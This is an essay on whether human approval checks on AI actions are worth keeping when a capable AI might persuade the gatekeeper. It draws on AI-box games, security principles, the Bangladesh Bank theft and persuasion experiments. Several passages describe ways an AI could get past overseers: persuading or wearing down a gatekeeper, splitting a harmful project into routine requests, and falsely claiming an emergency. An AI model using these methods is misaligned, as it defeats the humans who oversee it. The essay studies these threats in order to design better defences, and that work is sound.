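# The value of human checks that a capable AI could talk its way past

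## The persuadable gatekeeper and the reply in favour of keeping one

A human check is a point at which a person must approve, or can stop, an action that an AI system proposes. For example, an engineer might confirm each command before a coding agent runs it on a live server, or a bank employee might release payments that an automated system has prepared. The person whose approval the system needs is the gatekeeper. Human checks are appealing because a person may notice what the designers missed, and because somebody answers for the decision.

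People make mistakes, get tired and change their minds when someone argues well. A human check is defeatable if a capable enough system could get past it by persuading, deceiving or wearing down the gatekeeper. Every human check is probably defeatable in this sense. Whether a defeatable check is still worth having is an old question in computer security. Discussions of it in AI usually start from a thought experiment about a locked box.

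### The AI-box games

Suppose engineers build an AI far more intelligent than any person and seal it in a computer that can only exchange text with one gatekeeper, who can let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, published a short dialogue about whether this would be safe. One speaker proposes confining the AI this way, and the other replies that it would make the gatekeeper want to let it out. The first speaker cannot imagine any words that would have that effect, so the other offers a bet.

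Yudkowsky had by then made the bet twice, and both times the gatekeeper let him out. In March 2002 he played the AI in a private chat with Nathan Russell, who stood to collect $10 if he held out for the agreed time. In July he played David McFadzean for $20.

The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards set a minimum time for the conversation, and he advised at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including simply refusing or dropping out of character. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily opens the box, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase does not count. Real bribes and threats are forbidden. The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought people who read how a gatekeeper gave in would tell themselves that those words would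 never have worked on them. One reader's response to *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015), which describes a game in detail, supports his view. The reader answered that nobody worried about an unfriendly AI should have done what that gatekeeper did.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and stopped. In 2013 the pseudonymous player Tuxedage reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, after an earlier loss as the AI. Tuxedage then played the AI in two more paid games, to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost both. By the end of that year Tuxedage's tally was three wins and three losses, which seems to leave out the game won as gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*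 is a more recent account of a defeat, by another player.

A single release disproves the claim that no words could ever move a resolved gatekeeper, and the "AI" in these games was only a human with a keyboard. The results are close to useless as evidence about rates. Three wins in five games fits, at the usual 95 percent confidence, any underlying success rate from about 15 to about 95 percent, and that calculation treats the players as a random sample, which they were not. Yudkowsky at first accepted only opponents who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine losing, while Tuxedage took the highest bidders. The gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game said later that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods, and he went on supporting confinement for AI. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether an argument overwhelmed a gatekeeper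 or the gatekeeper thought losing would be good publicity for AI safety. Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default. A commenter on the same post, who warned that their memory was very fallible, recalled a series in which every gatekeeper but one gave in. Yudkowsky calls the games "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Yudkowsky's rules are a bigger problem here than sample size, because they remove most of what an institution would put around a real gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or require the AI to face a committee. If the gatekeeper runs a test on something the AI has provided, the AI player makes up the result. These rules fit the claim in dispute, which was about what one mind can do to another through a text terminal, and Yudkowsky suggested committees as a variant for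 others to try. The rules also handicap the AI player, since a real AI could bribe or trick people and could take months to do so. The games are therefore biased in both directions by unknown amounts, and they don't test delay or outside advice.

### The pessimist's argument

Behind the games stands an argument that does not need them:

1. The gatekeeper has to communicate with the system, because a system that nobody communicates with is no use to anyone.
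2. Persuasion works on people, including people who have resolved to resist it.
3. A more capable system persuades better.
4. So a capable enough system will get its approval sooner or later, and the check will fail.

Nearly the whole argument against relying on a human gatekeeper appears in a 2018 paper on whether it is safe to read messages from extraterrestrials, *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*. In its scenario, the message contains an AI, which scientists keep in a "box", an isolated computer. They have to converse with it, or there would be no point in running it. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for a little more computing power in return. At night it talks to a guard whose daughter is dying. Even if the guards hold firm, a cult may form around the AI, or a majority of the public may want it free, and a dictatorship strict enough to keep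 it locked up will fall one day. The paper concludes that even well-designed boxes are "useless".

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supports the claim that capability brings persuasiveness by comparing a superhumanly persuasive AI's influence on us to an intelligent adult's influence on a child. Such a system might also spend a long time earning a person's trust before manipulating them.

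The gatekeeper does need to communicate with the system, but designers can choose how much. Someone approving a payment needs an amount, a payee and a reason, and does not need to chat with the system every night. The argument relies mostly on the analogy with the child, which is weaker than it looks. A reader of Tuxedage's post proposed a test: find a two-year-old who hates you and convince them to eat their vegetables. Stubbornness is a defence, and it does not take much intelligence. But a gatekeeper in regular work cannot refuse every request, because that would amount to switching the system off. The gatekeeper must therefore be open to some reasons, and a harmful request can imitate those. Researchers have measured how persuasive current systems are, but the reply to the pessimist does not depend on their figures, because it holds even if all four steps of the argument are correct.

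### What "sooner or later" leaves open

A check that will eventually fail can still be worth having, because its worth depends on how a world with the check differs from a world without it. People keep safes, for example, even though a burglar with enough hours could drill through them. To conclude that the check is worth nothing, the pessimist must also assume that nothing of value happens before the failure or because of it.

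A check may be useful even if an AI eventually talks its way past it. It creates friction, which is the time, effort and risk it adds to an attempt, whether or not it stops the attempt. The added time is useful when it exceeds the response time, which is the time between noticing an attempt and being able to stop it. A check also creates exposure, because the system has to make its case to a person, where others can see it. Sometimes the gatekeeper refuses or raises the alarm. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse or report, written c for a whole check and p for a single attempt.

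Attempts to talk past a gatekeeper also leave traces. The strength of a trace as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the trace is if the request is harmful than if it is harmless. Suppose harmful requests ask to switch off logging 20 times as often as harmless ones do. If the odds of harm were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, seeing such a request raises them to 1 to 50, which is enough to justify a second look but not to conclude that the request is harmful.

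The drawbacks of keeping a gatekeeper are the working hours it takes, false assurance (more confidence in the check than its catch rate justifies), and the extra risk people take because of that assurance.

The pessimist can reply that if a system has a 1 percent chance of talking the gatekeeper into disabling every other safeguard, adding more safeguards can't make the whole more than 99 percent secure. This is correct, and it is a good reason not to give one persuadable person the power to disable everything. But it doesn't show that the gatekeeper should be removed, because that would also remove whatever protection they provide. The other safeguards also affect how often a system gets to try persuading the gatekeeper.

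### Work factor and compromise recording

Security engineers had names for the two main benefits long before anyone played the box game. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection into computers. They added two from the analysis of physical security, but warned that these apply to computers "only imperfectly".

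Work factor means comparing the cost of getting past a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would get through them all in less than half a second. Compromise recording means reliably recording that a breach has occurred, instead of building more elaborate mechanisms to prevent it. They picture an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will know. The owner can then respond, as an army can draw up a new plan if it knows the enemy has the old one.

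Their doubts apply almost unchanged to human gatekeepers. Attackers seldom defeat a computer by trying every possibility. They wait for a hardware failure or look for a programmer's mistake, and Saltzer and Schroeder saw no reliable way to estimate how long that takes. Similarly, nobody can count the arguments a system must try before one persuades a particular person at a particular time. Tampering is also easier to hide on a computer than on a physical cabinet, because a clever intruder can undo damage to data and erase the record of it. A gatekeeper whom the system has persuaded might erase that record for it.

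Smith (2012) reviewed the list decades later and found that most analysts and developers had come to embrace both principles: work factor is behind the demand for longer passwords and encryption keys, and event logging has become an essential part of any secure system. He also noted that work factors for different kinds of attack often cannot be compared, and that a 2009 textbook that Saltzer co-wrote left out both principles.

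A less famous passage of the 1975 paper describes something even closer to a human check. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about administrators with unrestrained authority, and they looked at how other institutions handle the problem. A manager may open an employee's locked cabinet, but only after getting the key from a security office, which records the request in a logbook. A police officer needs a warrant to search a house. They called the computer equivalent a prescript, a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that human judgment has a chance to intervene. The system might log who made a change, delay it for a day as a cooling-off period, or wait until a second person requests the same thing. Yudkowsky's rules take away devices much like these. Prescripts are meant to discourage abuse by letting in some independent judgment, and Saltzer and Schroeder did not present them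 as unbeatable. Elsewhere in the paper, they warned that concentrating on mechanisms that look impossible to defeat may breed false confidence.

### Three adversaries

Much of the disagreement about gatekeepers comes from people picturing different opponents. Three are worth keeping apart.

A weak adversary often fails to persuade the gatekeeper because its cover stories have holes or it asks for things that no honest task requires. The whole reply in favour of keeping the gatekeeper holds for such an adversary, and the check is useful mostly because the gatekeeper refuses its requests. Pessimists can accept this, since their argument was always about a more capable adversary.

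A persistent adversary succeeds with some probability on each attempt. Say the catch rate per attempt, p, is 0.9, and treat attempts as independent. Then one attempt gets through 10 percent of the time, at least one of ten attempts gets through 65 percent of the time, and by the forty-fourth the figure is 99 percent. This looks like the pessimist's "sooner or later" in numbers. But it assumes that the system can walk away from each refusal and try again. Let r be the chance that a refusal leads someone to shut the system down or otherwise end the campaign. The chance S that the system ever gets through satisfies S = (1 − p) + p(1 − r)S, which gives

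S = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − r)).

With p at 0.9, S is 100 percent if r is zero, about 53 percent if r is 0.1, about 18 percent if r is 0.5, and 10 percent if r is 1, meaning every refusal ends the matter. The pessimist is describing the case where r is zero. So the value of the check against a persistent adversary depends heavily on what people do after a catch. Treating the requests as independent is a simplification. Gatekeeper fatigue or a system that learned from each refusal would lower p as requests pile up, while a gatekeeper who grew suspicious would raise it.

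Most of the reply fails against an overwhelming adversary, one that persuades the gatekeeper at first contact. The gatekeeper no longer refuses requests and, once persuaded, sees nothing to report. The check delays the system only for the length of one conversation. Exposure helps only if people whom the system has not addressed are watching, and if watching does not expose them to the same persuasion. Safeguards that do not depend on the gatekeeper's judgment can still work, such as a waiting period that the gatekeeper cannot shorten and a record that neither the gatekeeper nor the system can alter. Even these need somebody else to look at the record and act before the harm is complete. The check is therefore worth nothing against an overwhelming adversary if the approved action does irreversible damage within minutes.

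## What delay buys, and when it buys nothing

A waiting period prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem during the wait and can still act. If an employee approves a harmful transfer on Monday and the software holds it until Tuesday, the transfer will go through on Tuesday unless someone catches it and stops it. People who guard nuclear material, defend computer networks and monitor arms treaties have each arrived at roughly this rule.

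### Detection, delay and response

*Access Delay*, a chapter of security engineer Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, starts from a shortage of guards. Few organisations can post a guard beside every asset, so after someone detects an intruder, barriers must delay the intruder while guards travel to the scene. Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, summarises Garcia's formula as a high enough probability of detection plus enough delay for a response. The formula gives little weight to deterrence.

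Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear security work for the US government, teaches the same idea with two timelines. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) shows one for the intruder, from the first action to the completed theft, and one for the defenders, from the first alarm to the arrival of guards, including the time needed to check that the alarm is real. The guards arrive in time only if their response takes less time than the intruder still needs when the alarm sounds. The last point on the intruder's route where an alarm leaves enough time is called the critical detection point. Delay before the first alarm doesn't help the guards, but it may deter some intruders, and training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory classify it as "deterrence".

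Suppose an AI system asks to copy a customer database to an outside server. An employee approves, the software holds the job for 24 hours, and the copying then takes 2 hours. The security team needs 4 hours to stop it, mostly to reach someone with the authority, so the team must learn of the problem within 22 hours of the approval. If a colleague reads the approval notice within an hour, the team has about 25 hours to act. If an automatic alert fires when copying begins, the team has only 2 hours, which is too late. If that alert is the company's only way of noticing, the hold makes the company no safer.

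Aragon shows that defenders can lose because the alarm comes late, the barriers give too little delay, or the response is slow. A slow response can make even instant detection useless. In February 2014 a pilot took over an Ethiopian Airlines flight, told ground control about the hijacking and landed in Geneva just after six in the morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort, because it did not fly before eight on weekdays.

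Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied the rule to computers. He considers a system secure if its protection lasts longer than detection and response take together. In his example, a jewellery shop's plate-glass window offers no protection, so if detection and response take 121 seconds, a thief has 121 seconds to work. Designers who measure protection in seconds no longer have to ask whether a barrier is unbreakable. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts about estimating how long a defence will last apply to a gatekeeper's resistance to persuasion, but not to a fixed hold, because the designer sets its length.

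Arms control added a threshold for which violations are worth detecting. In hearings on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as being able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", and so to deny the other side the benefit of the violation (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has applied this standard to past treaties. A book from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded from almost 40 years of experience that no other standard could keep a verification system workable.

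The missile treaty shows how much verification can miss and still meet the standard. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, but another 72 of a banned type were in three Eastern European countries. American officials learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of the ones it held. The United States called this a probable violation and pressed for the missiles' destruction, but still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper who misses small problems may be good enough, as long as somebody notices the serious ones in time.

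### How long a hold needs to be

The rule becomes a formula once noticing is a matter of chance. Let D be the length of a hold in hours, R the response time, and T the average time until somebody notices that the held action is harmful. Assume that the chance of noticing is the same in every hour. The chance that nobody has noticed after t hours is then exp(−t/T). Noticing helps only if it comes at least R hours before the hold ends, so the chance of stopping the action is

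1 − exp(−(D − R)/T)

if D is greater than R, and zero otherwise.

| Hold (D) | Response time (R) | Average time to notice (T) | Chance of stopping the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours | 34% |
| 48 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours | 60% |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 48 hours | 38% |
| 24 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 81% |
| 24 hours | 4 hours | 1,440 hours (two months) | about 1% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours | 0% |

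In this example, faster noticing helps more than a longer hold. Doubling the hold raises the chance of stopping the action from 34 to 60 percent, while cutting the average time to notice by three quarters raises it to 81 percent without making honest users wait longer. A company that required a 90 percent chance and could not speed up noticing would need a hold of nearly five days. The formula also shows that applying Schwartau's inequality to averages is risky, because a hold of 52 hours, which equals the average time to notice plus the response time, stops the action only 63 percent of the time.

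Nitze's definition is about denying the benefit, so D should last until nobody can undo the harm, which may be after the action runs. A bank that can recall a payment for two days after sending it has two extra days of D, but a company that leaks a database gets no extra time.

The assumption of a constant chance of noticing is convenient but often wrong. Offices close at night and at weekends, so a 24-hour hold that begins on Friday evening may contain no working hours. Reviewers may also never notice some harmful actions. Suppose they notice half of them after 8 hours on average and never notice the other half. A 24-hour hold then stops about 46 percent of the harmful actions and a 48-hour hold about 50 percent, and a longer hold would not stop more. An organisation can check whether it has these problems by planting harmless test requests and recording how long people take to report them.

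### Slowing the conversation itself

A hold delays the action after approval. Designers can also slow the argument before approval, and there is good experimental evidence on this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

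The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the same AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

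The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With replies held to about 92 seconds and a target of 51 words, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The likely reason is that the slowed AI made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation rather than about 37. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and whether people thought their partner had made things up had little relation to how much of what they heard was false.

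A limit on speed and length seems easy to impose, but it removed only the AI's lead over the debaters. The slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, so a gatekeeper protected by such a limit would still face something like a coached debating champion. The experiment also changed speed and length together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a separate experiment, halving the length of messages did not weaken persuasion, so the pauses may have mattered more, or messages may have to be cut by as much as they were here, more than 80 percent. The slowed AI also had no more turns than the fast one, whereas a system that works with the same gatekeeper every day could spread its 37 claims over a week. This suggests limiting the total length of its case as well as the rate.

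The people in these experiments were paid survey participants who had no duty to resist and weren't told whether they were talking to an AI. A gatekeeper, by contrast, knows whether a request comes from an AI, is expected to refuse some requests, and can check whether an invoice exists. Knowledge seems to help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But 48 percent of those who began opposed to a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. Moving from opposition to support resembles turning a refusal into an approval more closely than an average shift on a scale does.

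In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to what people do, at least when it costs them no more than a pound.

### Whether a persuaded gatekeeper cools off

Consumer law in many countries lets people who buy from a doorstep seller cancel within a set period, on the theory that a sales pitch wears off. If an AI system's arguments wore off in the same way, a hold could help even when only the gatekeeper looked at the request.

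Persuasion fades, but it takes months. In earlier experiments, a third to a half of the effect remained about a month after a conversation with an AI. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people rate the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

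These figures give little support to a cooling-off period of a day or two. If persuasion faded at a steady rate and a third to a half of the effect remained after a month, only 2 to 4 percent would be lost in the first day. The rate is probably not steady, though. Even if the effect only halved each month, about a tenth of a percent would remain after ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14 percent. Persuasion may therefore fade quickly at first and slowly later, and a good part of the loss could come in the first days. These experiments followed up after a month or more, so they cannot show whether a gatekeeper would cool off overnight.

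Even if a gatekeeper changes their mind completely during a delay, it makes no difference if nobody asks them again. A doorstep buyer has to act to cancel, and a gatekeeper who has approved something and moved on to other work may never think of it again. It is better to let the request lapse unless the gatekeeper confirms it a second time, and to keep the system from contacting the gatekeeper in the meantime. Otherwise the system can use the hold for more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the persuasive effect or add to it. A short hold is useful mainly because it gives the gatekeeper time to check facts and other people time to notice.

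### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal from Bangladesh's central bank, whose money was protected by checks that could be beaten. No AI was involved, but the case shows detection, delay and response both working and failing within a week. The bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. The hackers obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials and sent 35 orders on Thursday 4 February. US prosecutors later blamed North Korean hackers and put the amount at about $951 million, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*.

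The New York Fed at first rejected all 35 of the hackers' payment orders. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the orders did not name the correspondent banks that would normally receive the funds. The hackers filled in the missing details and sent the orders again the same day. This is an example of a check refusing a persistent adversary without any follow-up. The rejection delayed the thieves by a few hours and showed them what to correct.

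On the second attempt, five orders worth $101 million went through automatically. The other 30, worth about $850 million, did not, and human judgement was only part of the reason. The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* quotes the bank's explanation that software had flagged several orders in a batch of 30 for a sanctions check. Employees then read the flagged orders, found them suspicious and held them until Bangladesh Bank could explain them. A Reuters investigation, printed in The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, traced the alarm to the word "Jupiter", which was part of the receiving Philippine bank's address and, by chance, also the name of a tanker and a shipping company under sanctions over Iran. The Fed dates its suspicion to Thursday afternoon, while the Reuters sources say the name raised concern during a fuller review on Friday.

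Human reviewers held back 89 percent of the money, but only because a filter built for another purpose had flagged the orders for review. The five orders that went through also deserved a look. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, none of them to an individual, but four of these five paid individuals. Fed staff usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment request, and the Fed did not hold payments in the meantime.

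A spelling mistake in one order, which named a Sri Lankan "fundation", saved another $20 million. Das and Spicer (2016), in *How millions from Bangladesh heist disappeared in Philippines*, report that both the intermediary, Deutsche Bank, and a Sri Lankan bank asked Bangladesh Bank about it. The query led to the payment being cancelled and the money returned.

The remaining $81 million reached four accounts under false names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation. Someone withdrew $22.7 million on Friday afternoon. The other $58 million or so stayed in those accounts until Tuesday morning, so an accidental delay kept it inside the banking system for more than three days.

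Nobody managed to use those days. On Thursday evening the Fed asked Bangladesh Bank about orders it had not yet paid, and on Friday it asked about those it had already paid. The first query reached Dhaka at nearly four in the morning on the first day of the Bangladeshi weekend, and the hackers had sabotaged the bank's systems to block messages. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* reports that Bangladesh Bank discovered the fraud two days after the transfers, with few staff at work and a printer out of order. The bank took nearly four days to ask other banks to halt the payments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million*.

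Its request to freeze the accounts went to Manila late on Monday, a public holiday there. Employees of the Manila bank told a Senate committee that the messages were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent, so they went unread for most of Tuesday. By the time the bank froze the accounts that evening, $68,305 was left. Philippine law would not have allowed a freeze anyway until someone filed a criminal case.

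The response time, R, was longer than the delay, D, so under the formula the chance of stopping the $58 million was zero, even though people in New York had been suspicious since the first day. The thieves had lengthened R by sabotaging the messages and apparently by choosing the weekend. A designer who measures response time on an ordinary day will underestimate how long a thoughtful adversary can make it. The Fed later set up a 24-hour emergency line for its roughly 250 account holders, a sensible fix because it shortens R.

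Recovery has been slow. Excluding the Sri Lankan $20 million, Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* puts the sum recovered at about $14 million, while Das and Spicer put it at $18 million in 2016. A court in Dhaka has ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million. The Bangladeshi police have still not filed their investigation report, and on 25 November 2026 the news site bdnews24 reported the hundredth postponement.

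### Patient systems, parallel attempts and impatient users

The thieves were in a hurry because somebody would eventually notice that the money was missing. Delay hinders an adversary without a deadline much less. Sandia National Laboratories' training treats "protracted theft" as a separate concept, in which an insider takes material in amounts too small to attract attention. An AI system could likewise split a harmful project into requests that each look routine. If each request takes two months on average to notice, a hold would have to last about 25 days to give even the table's 34 percent chance of noticing it in time, and few organisations would accept that delay for routine work.

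Longer holds are the wrong remedy for a pattern of marginal violations. Hafemeister notes that when Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition of effective verification to the Senate in 1992, he added that verification should also detect such patterns, even when they pose no immediate risk. To do this, a human checker has to read months of approved requests together, which works only while the damage so far is still small or reversible.

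Making many requests at once can help either the system or its reviewers. Suppose a system makes ten harmful requests at once, each with a 24-hour hold, a 4-hour response time and a 48-hour average time to notice, and assume that reviewers notice each one independently. If they deal with each request separately, the chance that they stop all ten is about 1 in 50,000. If noticing any one request leads someone to freeze everything the system has pending, the chance is 98 percent. But the requests also compete for reviewers' attention. If each takes ten times as long to notice as a result, the chance of stopping all ten, even with the freeze, falls to 34 percent. That is the same as for a single request, so the system gains nothing by making more. In New York, flags close together in one batch made employees suspicious of the whole group, but the five earlier payments had already gone out.

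The people a hold protects may also remove it, because everyone has to wait even though few requests are harmful. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and a 24-hour hold stops 34 percent of those, users wait a combined total of about 29,000 days for each harmful action stopped. That may be reasonable for deleting backups or moving a bank's reserves, but it is absurd for editing a file. People get rid of delays they find absurd, as users of coding agents do when they switch off approval prompts. A hold is more likely to last if it covers only a short list of actions that nobody can undo.

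Even a short list needs some provision for emergencies, and a persuasive system can exploit it by describing its own request as an emergency. If the gatekeeper alone can waive the hold, the hold lasts only as long as it takes to persuade the gatekeeper. Requiring a waiver from a second person who has not been talking to the system preserves some of the delay, but it also slows the response to real emergencies.

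## Making the system argue where others can see

An AI system with free access can do harm without anyone noticing. A coding agent could switch off a server's logging with one command among the thousands it runs that day, and nobody would have a reason to look. If someone must approve the command, the agent has to ask for it and give a reason, such as that the disk is nearly full. A colleague who hasn't been talking to the agent can then read the request and check the disk, compare the reason with what the agent told another approver last week, or ask why it doesn't delete old files instead.

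Exposure of this kind can work even if the gatekeeper is easy to persuade, but somebody else has to see the request. Yudkowsky's games had almost no exposure, and approval in a private chat has little more. A company can get far more exposure from the same check by posting every request, with its stated reason, where a whole team will read it.

Showing the system's arguments to others might protect the gatekeeper, if people resist persuasion better once they know someone is attempting it. It might also inform observers, who can object even after the system has persuaded the gatekeeper. Most of the relevant experiments are about protecting the person in the conversation.

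### Hidden and open persuasion

Making a system argue openly would achieve little if it could change minds just as well by dropping hints. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared the two approaches by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing this. The second used the same chatbot without the instruction. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

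Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-way question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If views follow a bell curve, the covert arguments would move a person from the middle of the group past about 1 percent of the others, and the open conversation would move them past about 14 percent.

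This is reassuring, because a system that needs approval to act probably cannot get the same result by quietly influencing the gatekeeper's opinions over a couple of months. But the covert chatbot had to wait for its users to raise the subject, so they may have heard much less argument than the people in the open conversation. The experiment does not show how much of the covert chatbot's weaker effect came from hiding its aim and how much from having few chances to argue. An AI system that works with a gatekeeper every day can raise a subject itself.

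The result for open persuasion is less comforting, because a human check requires the system to argue openly. Arguing openly does not weaken the system's influence on the gatekeeper, and it may give the system an attentive listener it would otherwise lack. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI persuades well in experiments and poorly in politics because voters can ignore it. In one American campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Gatekeepers can't ignore the system as those voters did, because their job is to read its requests.

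Models have also swayed people who did not know a model was involved. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes covert AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum that changed minds at a rate matching the 98th percentile of real users.

### What awareness does for the gatekeeper

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument does little or nothing to protect people from being persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as geoengineering and drug imports. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the argument, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who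 saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved. Older participants were slightly more sceptical of messages with the AI label, according to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, but even for them the effect was small.

Knowing that an argument comes from an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. A gatekeeper with the same belief might approve a doubtful request because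 objecting seems futile. It would probably help if the system visibly revised its proposals when the gatekeeper objected.

Knowing what an AI is trying to do is more useful than knowing that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. People who saw no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, and people who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its goal. This group moved only 6.3 points and reported arguing back more in their heads. The label alone gave people little new information, since 98 to 99 percent of every group realised they had been chatting with an AI.

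Warning people about AI persuasion can reduce its effect, even without telling them which side the AI will take. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some first read a short notice that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Warnings cut the change in people's views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable extra effect.

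A company could put such a notice on every approval screen at almost no cost. But the participants read it only once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. Someone who handles fifty requests a day will soon stop reading the notice.

Suspicion can also make people resist good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short message calling the AI biased against the person's party made the correction 28 percent less effective, and people pushed back more. So a warning may mostly make gatekeepers refuse more of everything. It improves the check only if they become more resistant to harmful requests than to harmless ones, which these experiments did not measure.

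The protection may be smaller when the system has strong facts to offer. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory. The first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, 9.1 points when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, 11.9 points when the exchange was presented as a debate, and 13.8 points when the AI's answers were about half as long. None of these three changes made a detectable difference. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning clearly changed the result, cutting the fall to 3.8 points.

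The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the warning. Costello and colleagues estimated a 97 percent or higher probability that at least half of the effect survived. The warning is therefore unlikely to have halved the effect, as roughly happened in the policy experiments, but a reduction of about a quarter is still possible.

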